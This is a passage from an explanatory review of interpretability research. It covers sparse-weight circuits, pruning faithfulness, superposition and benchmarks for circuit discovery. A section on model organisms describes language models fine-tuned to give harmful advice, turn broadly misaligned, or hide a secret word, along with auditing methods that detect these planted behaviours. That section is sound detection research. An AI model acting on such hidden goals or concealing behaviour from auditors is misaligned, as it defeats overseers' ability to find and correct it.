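These circuits have much finer units than the attention heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit. A node is one neuron, one channel inside an attention head, or one point where a layer reads from or writes to a residual channel. An edge is one nonzero weight. A pruning algorithm learns which nodes to keep, balancing task error against the number of nodes, and fixes every other node at its average activation over the training data. The usual target was a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for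 the right token.

The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than a dense model's. Both models had similar loss on ordinary code, so the circuits weren't smaller simply because the sparse model was worse at predicting. When the researchers removed a circuit and left the rest of the model running, performance on the task collapsed.

### Closing a quotation

A Python string must close with the same kind of quote that opened it, single or double. The model takes an input such as `print("hello` and predicts whether the next token is `")` or `')`.

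An attention head calculates a query from the current token and a key from each token it could read from. It gives the most weight to tokens whose keys match the query, and copies another quantity, called the value, from those tokens.

1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron is active on both kinds of opening quote. Another is positive on `("` and negative on `('`.
2. An attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron's signal as its key. Its query is always about the same positive number, so the head reads mainly from the opening quote.
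3. The head copies the other neuron's signal as its value. A positive value raises the score of `")`, and a negative one raises the score of `')`.

The complete circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. The two neurons and the head's key and value channels have 41 edges in total, so most of their connections play no part in this task. Gao and colleagues think that with so few connections, someone could have found the circuit without any examples of the task. Across the training data, the channel that carries the head's output was positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and close to zero elsewhere. Some other nodes were less consistent.

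### Counting brackets

Another task is to close a list with `]` if it is flat and `]]` if it is nested. The embedding of an opening bracket writes to three channels, which an attention head combines into one signal. This head attends equally to all the tokens so far, so it outputs the signal's average. A second head uses this average as its query and responds only when the average is high enough. Its response raises the score of `]]`.

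The network therefore measures how common opening brackets are rather than how many there are. The following table uses made-up lengths and a threshold of 0.05 to show how this could go wrong.

| Text | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 1 | 25 | 0.04 | `]` |
| Nested list | 2 | 25 | 0.08 | `]]` |
| Flat list after a comment with a stray bracket | 2 | 30 | 0.07 | `]]` (wrong) |
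| Long nested list | 2 | 100 | 0.02 | `]` (wrong) |

Gao and colleagues found both errors in the real model. Stray brackets in a comment made the model close a flat list twice. In long nested lists, it predicted too few closing brackets as the average fell. The long-list error occurred in the pruned circuit, the full model, and dense models of similar ability.

This is stronger evidence than a small circuit with a low loss, because the researchers used the mechanism to predict mistakes on inputs they hadn't used to find it. It is weaker evidence about the dense models, which may also average over the text but could lose track of brackets in a long list for other reasons.

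The bracket circuit is less tidy than the quotation circuit. Gao and colleagues simplified it by hand, partly because a further attention layer seemed only to amplify the averaged signal. To check this, they replaced that layer's contribution with a simple function of the original signal. The loss on ordinary code rose by 0.0007, compared with 0.004 when they removed the contribution. The six channels they describe have 283 edges, and the attention channels and neurons they left out have another 1,217. They doubt that anyone could trace this circuit without examples of the task.

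The researchers interpreted three circuits, spending about a day on each, and chose tasks whose circuits looked simple. In the third, the model tracks whether a variable is a set or a string. One head copies the variable's name to the place where the code assigns its value, and a later head uses the name to look up the value. The researchers could only partly interpret the individual nodes.

### When pruning changes the mechanism

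A pruning algorithm searches for a few nodes that can do the task while every other node is held fixed. The nodes it finds may do the task differently from the full network. *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) tested for this in sparse models trained on short English stories.

The main result mostly held up. On two of three tasks, circuits were smaller in the sparse models than in a dense model. On the third, deciding whether a sentence ends in a question mark, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was not as large.

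But pruning could also find a circuit for a nonsense task. The original task was to continue phrases such as "when Leo went home," with "he" or "she". Drori changed the right answers to "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. No sensible language model would do this, yet pruning found a very small circuit, of about 30 nodes, that did it with over 95% accuracy. The circuit for the real task had about 10 nodes.

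Even on real tasks, the pruned circuits sometimes worked differently from the full models. In one full model, an attention head attended mainly to the name. In the pruned circuit, the same head attended equally to every token and got the right answer only because pruning had kept value channels that were nearly inactive except on names. One node was positive on men's names in a full model but negative on women's names in the circuit.

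A further experiment used sentences such as "when Mia was at the store, Leo urged", which should continue with "her". Every sentence used for pruning named one man and one woman, so two rules gave the right answer:

- Use the pronoun that matches the first name.
- Use the pronoun that doesn't match the second name.

If the second name is Rita instead of Leo, the first rule still gives "her", but the second rule gives "him". The full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81% on sentences with two names of the same gender, so it can't have relied on the second rule alone. Drori pruned the model 100 times with different random starting points, and 77 of the resulting circuits reached the target loss. Many of these gave the right pronoun almost no probability when both names had the same gender.

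Pruning can mislead partly because transformers rescale the residual stream before each layer processes it. Removing most nodes reduces the stream's magnitude, so the rescaling amplifies what is left, and a few minor contributors can appear sufficient. When Drori kept the scale at its value in the full model, the circuits became much larger. This improved the circuits' answers on same-gender sentences in a larger model but made them worse in a smaller one.

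These experiments don't directly refute the quotation and bracket circuits. Drori replaced the values of removed nodes with zero instead of the averages that Gao and colleagues used, because zeros usually gave smaller circuits. Averages might have been more faithful, but with them a circuit for matching a pronoun to a name needed about 100 nodes. The bracket circuit also has support from the errors it predicted in the full model. The 16-fold difference in size has no such support, because it comes from the pruning method. Researchers would need to repeat the comparison with a more faithful method to know whether the difference holds.

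A commenter on Drori's post proposed removing random or deliberately difficult subsets of the nodes outside the circuit, because pruning that always removes all of them together can discard important nodes whose effects cancel out. Drori concludes that the pruning algorithm is flawed, but not that sparse training is a mistake.

### Explaining one weight at a time

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* studies weights one at a time, without pruning. It sets a weight to zero and records where in a large body of text the model's predictions change most. A language model then writes a short Python function to identify those places, for example by checking whether the current token is "import" or "from".

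To test the function, the researchers restore the weight only where the function predicts it matters. Suppose removing the weight raises the loss from 2.000 to 2.010, and restoring it in those places lowers the loss to 2.001. The function then accounts for 90% of the effect. Restoring the weight everywhere else should have almost no effect. An explanation passes if it scores at least 75% on the first check and at most 25% on the second, and if it covers no more than half of the text. It must also pass on text the language model hasn't seen.

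| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable explanation |
|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 15% |
| Drori's sparse model | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model | 0.4% |

The fairest comparison is between Drori's two models, which share an architecture and training text. It supports the claim that sparse training makes a network easier to read, and it doesn't rely on the disputed pruning method. But most nonzero weights in the sparse models still have no reliable explanation. About a quarter of the weights whose removal does the most damage have a reliable explanation.

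The explanations also describe when a weight matters, not what it computes. For instance, one neuron that responds to numbers has nine input weights, some of which matter for one-digit numbers and others for longer ones. Most of the Python functions check only a token and its neighbours. They can't easily express longer-range conditions such as "inside an open string", so the method may miss weights that depend on those conditions.

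### Bridges to a dense model

Nobody is likely to use a weight-sparse model for its own sake, so Gao and colleagues also tried using one to explain a dense model they had already trained. They trained the sparse model with converters called bridges, which link the two models before each attention and MLP layer. Each bridge has an encoder that turns the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and a decoder that does the reverse.

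Training rewards the bridges for predicting one model's activations from the other's. It also rewards hybrid runs that give the same output as the dense model. In a hybrid run, the early layers come from one model and the later layers from the other. A four-layer model has four attention layers and four MLP layers, which could be mixed in 256 ways, but training only covers runs that switch models once.

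The researchers then tested whether a change to one readable channel in the sparse model would have the expected effect in the dense one.

- **Quotation marks.** They gave the dense model a double-quoted string and calculated how the sparse model's quote-type channel would change if the quotes were single. They converted this change through the bridge and added it to the dense model's activations. The probability of a single closing quote rose steeply.
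- **Colons.** A line beginning `while True` should end in a colon, but `return True` should not. The researchers took a channel that marks lines beginning with words such as "while" and "if", and changed it on a `return True` line as though the line began with "while". The dense model became more likely to add a colon, but the effect was weaker.

Both results suggest that the dense model represents something close to what the sparse channel represents, and uses it to choose the next token. They don't show that the two models calculate it in the same way, because the dense model could identify the quote type by a different method and still respond to the change. Gao and colleagues call the work preliminary and chose both channels by hand.

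### Costs and limits

Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. This is partly because graphics processors are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers, and the nonzero weights in a sparse model are scattered. On Nvidia's H100 chip, the units designed for such blocks can do about 989 trillion operations per second, compared with about 60 trillion for the chip's other units. Better software and training would help, but Gao and colleagues argue that even specialised chips could not fully close the gap.

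In *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao describes having to pretrain new models as a downside "that we put up with because it makes the circuits really clean". But in more complex tasks, concepts are still spread across several nodes that also have other functions. Some nodes, such as the bracket average, carry information in the size of their activation, so an explanation has to account for how active they are as well as whether they are on or off.

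Scale is another limit. Gao and colleagues could not keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still describe this as a challenge in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. Sheng and Fu (2026) trained larger sparse networks for *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*. These had about 416 million weights, of which around 100 million were nonzero at the main setting, which held 75% at zero. But Sheng and Fu used the networks to compare ways of extracting circuits for simple logical proofs, and did not test whether people could understand the networks more generally.

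Other researchers have tried to avoid training from scratch. Deleting weights from a finished network may not make its circuits smaller. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) reports that deleting weights made a vision transformer's weights more modular, but its circuits for recognising particular kinds of object became slightly larger.

In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) had more success by replacing each weight matrix with the product of two sparse ones. Each unit between the two matrices reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs. They did this for all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 small, then briefly retrained the nonzero values. The resulting model had a loss of 3.44, compared with 3.45 for a model of similar sparsity trained from scratch on about 140 times as much text.

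The two models' circuits were about equally good on two of four tasks. On the other two, ablating the circuits of the model trained from scratch did little or no harm, so those circuits were not necessary for the behaviour. The method could produce sparse circuits with far fewer resources. But about 32% of the weights in both models were nonzero, compared with 0.1% in Gao and colleagues' sparsest models, so the comparison provides little evidence about the models that are easiest to read.

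### Limiting neurons instead of weights

An earlier approach restricted how many neurons are strongly active at once. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues proposed the softmax linear unit, which multiplies each neuron's input by that neuron's share of a softmax over the whole layer:

output of neuron *i* = *uᵢ* × *e*^*uᵢ* / Σ *e*^*uⱼ*,

where *uᵢ* is the neuron's input and the sum covers all the neurons in the layer. Large inputs suppress small ones. In a layer with four neurons and inputs of 4, 1, 1 and 0, the first neuron's output is 3.58, while the next two fall to 0.04. This encourages individual neurons to specialise, and more of them responded to a single recognisable concept, at little or no cost to the model's predictions.

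However, the weakly active neurons still mixed many concepts. Barez and colleagues explain that a later step, layer normalization, can make their signals strong again. This step subtracts the average of the layer's activations and divides by their spread. The table shows its effect on two sets of inputs.

| Inputs | After the softmax linear unit | After layer normalization |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 1, 1, 0 | 3.58, 0.04, 0.04, 0 | 1.73, −0.57, −0.57, −0.60 |
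| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.37, 0.37, 0, 0 | 1, 1, −1, −1 |

In the second row, no neuron dominates and the outputs are small, but normalization enlarges them, so a concept spread over the first two neurons can still strongly affect later layers. The most active neurons would be easier to read, but someone who looked only at those could miss what the others were doing.

A stricter version sets all but a fixed number of neurons to exactly zero, which leaves nothing in them to amplify. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on children's stories with 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer, at most eight of which could be active on any token. An AI model wrote descriptions of 100 neurons and used them to predict which texts would activate each one. Its predictions were right 87% of the time, compared with 61% for neurons in a dense model with the same loss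 and 50% for guessing.

Given "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model continues with "eat". When Korznikov and colleagues set all but 11 neurons to zero, "eat" kept 95% of its original probability. Setting only those 11 to zero left about 20%. The circuit covers a single prompt and doesn't explain the attention layers. The researchers also found it by searching for a small set of neurons that preserves the answer, so Drori's doubts apply to it too.

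### Networks that convert to code

In *Learning Transformer Programs*, Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) trained networks, called Transformer Programs, that a computer can convert directly into readable code, so there is no need to search for a circuit. Tracr works in the opposite direction, starting from a program that a person writes.

*Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024) explains that a Transformer Program keeps each variable in its own part of the residual stream, as a compiled network does. Each part of the network that reads from the stream must select a particular variable, not a blend of several. Ordinary training cannot move gradually between these choices, so it adjusts the probability of each one instead. Researchers then extract a program with definite choices.

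The code describes the whole network, so no pruning step can change the mechanism. Researchers can also look for mistakes with ordinary debugging tools. Friedman and colleagues obtained working programs for several artificial and real tasks.

However, the restriction makes training much harder. The networks struggled with longer inputs and often learned needlessly complicated programs. For many of the tasks, people can write a Transformer Program that is always right, but training did not find one. Friedman and colleagues also acknowledge that a large program might be hard to understand, even if a reader could trace every step.

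## Whether findings in built networks hold in trained ones

Readable networks such as Transformer Programs help explain ordinary networks only if the two have enough in common. Researchers can compare the weights and activations of a built network with those of a trained one, or check whether the same interpretability tool behaves similarly on both. They can also derive a prediction from the built network and test it on a trained one, as Gao and colleagues did when they found that dense models also make bracket errors in long lists. A successful prediction is the best evidence of the three, because networks with similar weights can still run different algorithms.

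### How realistic InterpBench is

Gupta and colleagues trained the transformers in InterpBench to follow known algorithms, penalizing effects from components outside those algorithms. They then compared these transformers with ordinary ones trained on the same tasks from examples alone, looking at both the weights and how interpretability tools behaved on them.

InterpBench plotted the weights in one matrix of the first MLP layer for networks that calculate what fraction of the tokens are "x". Most of the compiled network's weights were zero, while the InterpBench network's weights had nearly the same distribution as the ordinary network's. This is a weak test of realism, because shuffling the weights in a matrix would ruin the network without changing their distribution.

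To compare tool behaviour, Gupta and colleagues ran ACDC, the automatic search that deletes unimportant connections, on all three kinds of network. They replaced the activations of every component it rejected with their averages and measured the remaining accuracy, repeating this at different thresholds to see how accuracy changed as ACDC rejected more components. On 11 randomly chosen tasks, the changes in the ordinary network consistently correlated better with those in the InterpBench network than with those in the compiled one. The results also suggest that circuits are harder to find in InterpBench networks than in compiled ones, so a tool's success on compiled networks may make it look better than it is.

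One remaining difference is that InterpBench networks have very small gradients, possibly because Gupta and colleagues trained them until they passed every interchange test. This can distort the results of tools such as attribution patching, which estimates the effect of a swap by multiplying the change in an activation by the gradient. If a swap changes an activation by 3 and the gradient is 0.001, the estimated effect is 0.003, even if the swap would actually change the answer.

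Gupta and colleagues describe InterpBench as a worst-case test, arguing that if a tool fails on such simple networks, it won't work on large language models. The small gradients weaken this argument, because a tool might fail on InterpBench for a reason that doesn't apply to ordinary networks.

Each InterpBench network also performs only one task, whereas a language model performs many with the same weights. The networks have so few features that the features need not overlap, which is why Gupta and colleagues did not use them to test sparse autoencoders. The ordinary networks in the comparison were just as small and specialised, so the tests provide little evidence of how closely InterpBench networks resemble a language model.

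### More features than dimensions

Researchers often criticise compiled networks for lacking superposition, but much of the case for superposition comes from small artificial networks. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained networks to compress a list of features into fewer numbers and reconstruct the list. They chose the features and how many numbers the networks could compress them into, and training set the weights.

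Suppose a network has to pass two features, x₁ and x₂, through a single number, h. Each feature is usually 0 and otherwise lies between 0 and 1. The network could use h for x₁ and ignore x₂, or it could store x₁ as a positive number and x₂ as a negative one:

h = x₁ − x₂

reconstructed x₁ = max(0, h)

reconstructed x₂ = max(0, −h)

| x₁ | x₂ | h | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 and 0 |
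| 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 and 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 and 0 (wrong) |

Superposition causes errors only when both features, x₁ and x₂, are active. If each is active independently with probability p, and its active values are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the average total squared error is p²/3. If the network does not encode x₂ and always outputs its average value, this error is p/3 − p²/4.

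| p | Error with superposition | Error when ignoring x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.003 | 0.031 |
| 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.104 |
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.083 |

Superposition is better when features are rare, and the advantage switches at p = 4/7. Elhage and colleagues found a sharp change of this kind in their trained networks and called it a phase change. In networks with more dimensions, the features' directions formed regular shapes, such as triangles and pentagons in two dimensions and tetrahedrons in three.

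These experiments showed that training can produce superposition without anyone designing it, at least in small networks with rare features and fewer dimensions than features. Elhage and colleagues also showed that a network can perform some calculations on overlapping features. But they did not show that language models work under the same conditions. They chose the features in their toy models and how often each was active, and nobody knows either of these for a language model. They warned that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

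The toy models also don't establish why any particular neuron in a trained network responds to several unrelated things, a property known as polysemanticity. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes this property from superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. For example, two neurons could store one feature as the activations (1, 1) and another as (1, −1). Both neurons would respond to both features, but this isn't superposition because the number of features doesn't exceed the number of dimensions.

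Researchers nevertheless designed tools around the hypothesis. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) believed that the MLP layer of a one-layer transformer probably used superposition, so in *Towards Monosemanticity* they used a sparse autoencoder to extract more features than the layer had neurons.

### The cat-and-car neuron

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the classic evidence for superposition, including some he had helped find. That evidence came from InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network. One of its neurons responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and almost no neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret.

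In 2019, Cammarata and Olah also found a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into neurons for dogs. They thought the network was storing the car feature across these neurons so that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now says that no later neuron uses that combination, and he knows of no other published circuit that fits the description. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, he also has a simpler explanation for the cat-and-car neuron, that it responds to a V shape found in both.

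His best evidence comes from retraining the network with later improvements to its architecture but the same size and training data. In the new version, 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. The new network had the same shortage of neurons, so the shortage can't fully explain the original mixtures.

Cammarata also trained versions of the image network that differed in size by a factor of 300. The toy models predicted that the smaller versions would combine more unrelated features in the same neurons, but their neurons covered broader categories instead. For example, a small network might have one neuron for cars where a larger one had several for different kinds of car. This result depends on Cammarata's judgement of which concepts are related.

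One possible reason is that the features in the basic toy model have nothing in common, so the network can only keep them apart, overlap them or drop some of them. Real concepts share many properties, so a network with too few neurons can also group similar ones together.

### Neurons in language models

Cammarata makes a similar claim about language models. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, he estimated that roughly 90% of neuron poles had one main job. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, so a neuron that can be both positive and negative has two. Another 7% or so had two related jobs, and about 2% to 4% were not yet understood. In 2023, his project at OpenAI had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

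The new figure depends on what counts as one job. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who hadn't followed the neuron through training might think it had two unrelated jobs. He says the percentage also depends on how many weak activations are included and is only a rough guide.

Counting poles separately also hides one kind of superposition. In the two-feature example, h represents one feature when it is positive and another when it is negative, so each pole has exactly one feature even though the two features share a dimension. The 90% estimate is therefore evidence that most neurons aren't arbitrary mixtures, but not that a network has at most one feature per neuron.

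In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap of Anthropic published *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, which looks at what neurons add to the residual stream as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active on a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on another about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases the neuron helps produce the word "John", though the questions otherwise seem unrelated.

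Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most of those layers. To make a model get a fact wrong, they usually had to change many neurons, but these generally represented concepts related to the fact. Facts can therefore be spread over many neurons without being hidden in unrelated ones.

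The technical companion to Cammarata's essay, by Tigges and colleagues, also found that most neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B had one role or one dominant role, but that some were genuinely polysemantic. The model is a mixture of experts, which sends each token to a few of its many groups of neurons. For each token, Tigges and colleagues set the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen groups to zero. This increased the loss by only 2.9%, which suggests that the model's output for each token depends mostly on a small share of those neurons.

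A small share of a model's neurons can still be a large number of neurons. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needs per token if its loss may rise by the same 2.9%. The table gives the results for the smallest and largest models in Google's Gemma 3 family.

| Model size | Share of neurons needed | Number of neurons needed |
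|---|---|---|
| 270 million parameters | 37.9% | 14,000 |
| 27 billion parameters | 21.5% | 286,000 |

Even if every neuron in the larger model had a simple description, nobody could read 286,000 descriptions for every token. The study also found that the 7.8% figure for the Goodfire model leaves out a group of neurons that is active on every token. Including them raises the share of active neurons that the model keeps under Goodfire's rule to about 18%.

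Several researchers told MIT Technology Review that the essay changes less than its reception suggested. As *Media Monitor* reports, Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch and said it doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that people understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the big picture.

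These objections are compatible with most of the evidence about neurons. Hilton's objection is about how much of a model researchers can explain. Someone could know what every neuron does without knowing how the neurons combine to produce an answer. Cammarata accepts that some people have taken his claims too far, and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

### Superposition in the residual stream

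The toy models may also describe one part of a transformer better than another. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects to find superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons. One reason is that the stream needs more compression, because all the layers use it. In GPT-2 small, 36,864 neurons write to a stream with only 768 dimensions. Another reason is that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference, and correcting the errors would probably not be worthwhile.

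If features do share the stream, this should leave traces in the weights. In the two-feature example, the network reconstructs x₁ from h, which also contains −x₂, so it has a connection from x₂ to the reconstruction of x₁ that only causes errors. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) predicted in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* that such connections, called interference weights, would also occur between the features and output scores of a trained one-layer language model.

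Evidence from large models is suggestive. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) recall that many connections between features in Claude 3.5 Haiku go unused across millions of tokens because the features they connect are never active together. Anthropic researchers had suggested that these connections were interference weights, but had no further evidence.

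To study the question more directly, Turner and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer and calculated the connections between its tokens, positions, features and output scores. They scored each connection by how strongly it affects the output and whether the effect helps the model's predictions, and counted irrelevant or harmful connections as interference. A poor choice of features might also produce useless connections, so this evidence depends partly on the method used to find the features.

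### A toy model that computed something else

A finding about a built network can only carry over to trained networks if it was right about the built one. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) designed a toy model that seemed to compute 100 functions with only 50 neurons, which they called compressed computation. The network received 100 inputs, most of them 0 and the rest between −1 and 1, and had to output x + max(0, x) for each input x. A residual connection carried x to the output, so the neurons only had to compute max(0, x).

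A network without superposition could use one neuron for each of 50 inputs and ignore the other 50. An active input x is negative half the time, when max(0, x) is 0. The other half, its average square is 1/3. Ignoring an input therefore adds an average squared error of 1/6 when it is active, and ignoring half of the inputs gives an average of 1/12, or about 0.0833, per active input. The trained network had a lower error, as it should if it used superposition. But Braun and colleagues suspected that its solution might depend less on active inputs being rare than superposition would.

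*Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues, 2026) traced the improvement to a side effect of the design. Before the MLP layer, the network gives each input a random direction in a 1,000-dimensional space. These directions aren't exactly at right angles, so each output also picks up a little of the other inputs through the residual connection. For example, if the directions of two inputs overlap by 0.03, a value of 1 on the first input adds 0.03 to the second's output.

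If E is the matrix of random directions and f(x) is what the neurons contribute, the network's output is

EᵀEx + f(x).

For this to equal x + max(0, x), the neurons have to compute

f(x) = max(0, x) + Mx, where M = I − EᵀE

and I is the matrix that leaves x unchanged. The designers had intended the neurons to compute only max(0, x), but training also rewarded them for cancelling the mixing between inputs.

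Bhagat and colleagues simplified the network so that they could control M directly. When they removed M, the network's loss on sparse inputs was no longer below 0.0833. When they increased the size of M's random entries, the loss fell until the standard deviation of the entries reached about 0.03.

To test whether the mixing had only helped the network find a solution in superposition during training, Bhagat and colleagues took a network trained with mixing and continued training it without mixing. The loss immediately returned to the level of a network that ignores half its inputs, so the improvement depended on the mixing itself. They could not fully reverse-engineer the network, which is why their title includes "probably".

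A later version did what the original designers had hoped for. In *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) removed the residual connection and trained the network on the fourth power of its errors instead of the square. The fourth power penalizes large errors more heavily. Suppose a network can either get one function right and make an error of 1 on another, or make an error of 0.8 on both. The first option has the lower total under squared error (1 versus 1.28), but the second has the lower total under the fourth power (about 0.82 versus 1).

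| Errors | Sum of squares | Sum of fourth powers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.8 and 0.8 | 1.28 | 0.82 |

Squared errors favour learning some functions and ignoring the rest, and the network trained with them learned half of the 100 functions. Fourth powers favour learning all the functions about equally well, and the network trained with them did so. Its loss was about 28 times lower than that of a network that computes only half. Each input activated five to seven neurons, and each neuron responded to 10 to 12 inputs.

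Computing in superposition is therefore possible, and training can produce it. But the result depended on the choice of loss, and language models normally train on a different one, based on the probability they assign to the next token. The toy model doesn't show whether that loss also leads to computation in superposition.

### Traces left by narrow fine-tuning

Researchers also turn full language models into test cases called model organisms. They fine-tune a model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, until it has a behaviour they have chosen, such as repeating a false fact. They don't choose the mechanism that produces the behaviour, so they know what a tool should find but not where in the network.

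Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 model organisms made from seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts, and six had learned to give bad advice on subjects such as medicine, which also made them misbehave more generally. Six more played a game in which they had to hide a secret word. The remaining model showed a preference for cats after training only on lists of numbers.

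The researchers ran each organism and the original model on 10,000 texts unrelated to the fine-tuning data. For each of the first five tokens, they calculated the average difference between the two models' activations in the middle layer. They used an existing technique to translate these differences into words. Between 20% and 80% of the top 20 words were relevant to the fine-tuning data. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the words included "Culinary". Adding the differences to a model's activations also made it write text like its fine-tuning data.

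Minder and colleagues measured how much this reveals by asking an AI agent based on GPT-5 to work out what each model had learned. Another model graded the agent's answers from 1 to 5, where 2 usually meant the agent had identified the general topic.

| What the agent could use | Grade of at least 2 | Grade of at least 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences and no questions | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences and 5 questions to the models | 91% | 30% |
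| 50 questions to the models | 39% | 1% |

The traces were much weaker after broader training. Fine-tuning a model to chat left little or no detectable trace, and training on a somewhat broader subject left a partial one. A tool that can find planted behaviours in these model organisms might therefore miss behaviours that a model acquired in ordinary training.

Minder and colleagues think the traces are a form of overfitting. Because every fine-tuning example is about the same subject, the model can improve its predictions by keeping that subject active all the time. To test this, they replaced the fine-tuned model's activations along the direction of the difference with the original model's. Predictions on the fine-tuning data got worse in all three models tested, while predictions on unrelated text improved in two.

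Adding unrelated text to the fine-tuning data mostly removed the traces. Even one unrelated text for every ten fine-tuning examples made a considerable difference, and with equal amounts no agent averaged a grade above 2. But the models also learned the false facts less well, especially Llama 3.2 1B. Minder and colleagues recommend using as much unrelated text as possible while checking that the model still learns the intended behaviour.

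The same problem could affect newer evidence for neuron-based methods. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, report that neurons help an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. Their test cases included models with emergent misalignment and subliminal learning, and Minder and colleagues had found readable traces in both kinds. A harder test would use models fine-tuned on data with enough unrelated text to remove those traces.

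## Grading reverse-engineering methods on networks with known circuits

Researchers can test a reverse-engineering method on a network whose circuit they already know. They run the method without giving it the circuit, then compare the edges it returns with the true ones. On an ordinary network, they can check only whether the returned circuit reproduces the network's behaviour, and a wrong circuit can do that too.

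### Scoring a list of edges

Most methods score each edge by how much it seems to matter, and the researcher decides how many of the top edges to keep. A kept edge is a true positive if it belongs to the real circuit and a false positive if it doesn't. Suppose a network has six edges, only A and C form the circuit, and a method ranks the edges A, B, C, D, E, F. Keeping the top two gives one true positive (A) and one false positive (B).

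| Edges kept | Circuit edges found | Other edges kept |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 of 2 | 0 of 4 |
| A, B | 1 of 2 | 1 of 4 |
| A, B, C | 2 of 2 | 1 of 4 |
| A, B, C, D | 2 of 2 | 2 of 4 |
| All six | 2 of 2 | 4 of 4 |

The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots the share of circuit edges kept against the share of non-circuit edges kept. The area under it is 0.5 × 0.25 + 1 × 0.75 = 0.875. This is also the chance that a randomly chosen circuit edge ranks above a randomly chosen non-circuit edge, which happens in seven of the eight possible pairs. A perfect ranking scores 1, and random rankings average 0.5.

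The area under the ROC curve can make a method look better than it is when the circuit is small. Suppose six of a network's 110 edges form the circuit, and a method ranks six wrong edges first and the six circuit edges next. Each circuit edge outranks 98 of the 104 edges outside the circuit, so the area is 0.94, but the method's top six edges include none of the circuit.

### Rankings on InterpBench

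Gupta and colleagues compared five methods on the 16 main InterpBench networks. ACDC tests edges by swapping in values from a contrasting input. Two versions of subnetwork probing train a mask to switch off as many nodes or edges as possible while preserving the network's answers. Attribution patching estimates the effect of each swap from a gradient, and a variant with integrated gradients averages the gradient over several points between the original and contrasting inputs.

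The table compares ACDC with each of the other methods. The effect size is the chance that a randomly chosen ACDC score is higher than a randomly chosen score from the other method, so 0.5 means no difference.

| ACDC compared with | p-value | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Node-level subnetwork probing | 0.0004 | 0.742 |
| Edge-level subnetwork probing | 0.028 | 0.541 |
| Attribution patching | 0.00006 | 0.910 |
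| Attribution patching with integrated gradients | 0.099 | 0.555 |

ACDC clearly beat node-level probing and plain attribution patching. Its advantage over edge-level probing was statistically significant but tiny, and its difference from attribution patching with integrated gradients was not statistically significant.

In the tests Conmy and colleagues ran when they introduced ACDC, node-level probing did about as well as ACDC. Those tests covered fewer tasks and relied mostly on circuits that people had found by hand, which may be wrong. Gupta and colleagues checked one of these circuits, the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small, and found that some components outside it had larger effects than some inside it. Swapping the activation of the first MLP layer, which is not in the circuit, changed almost every answer.

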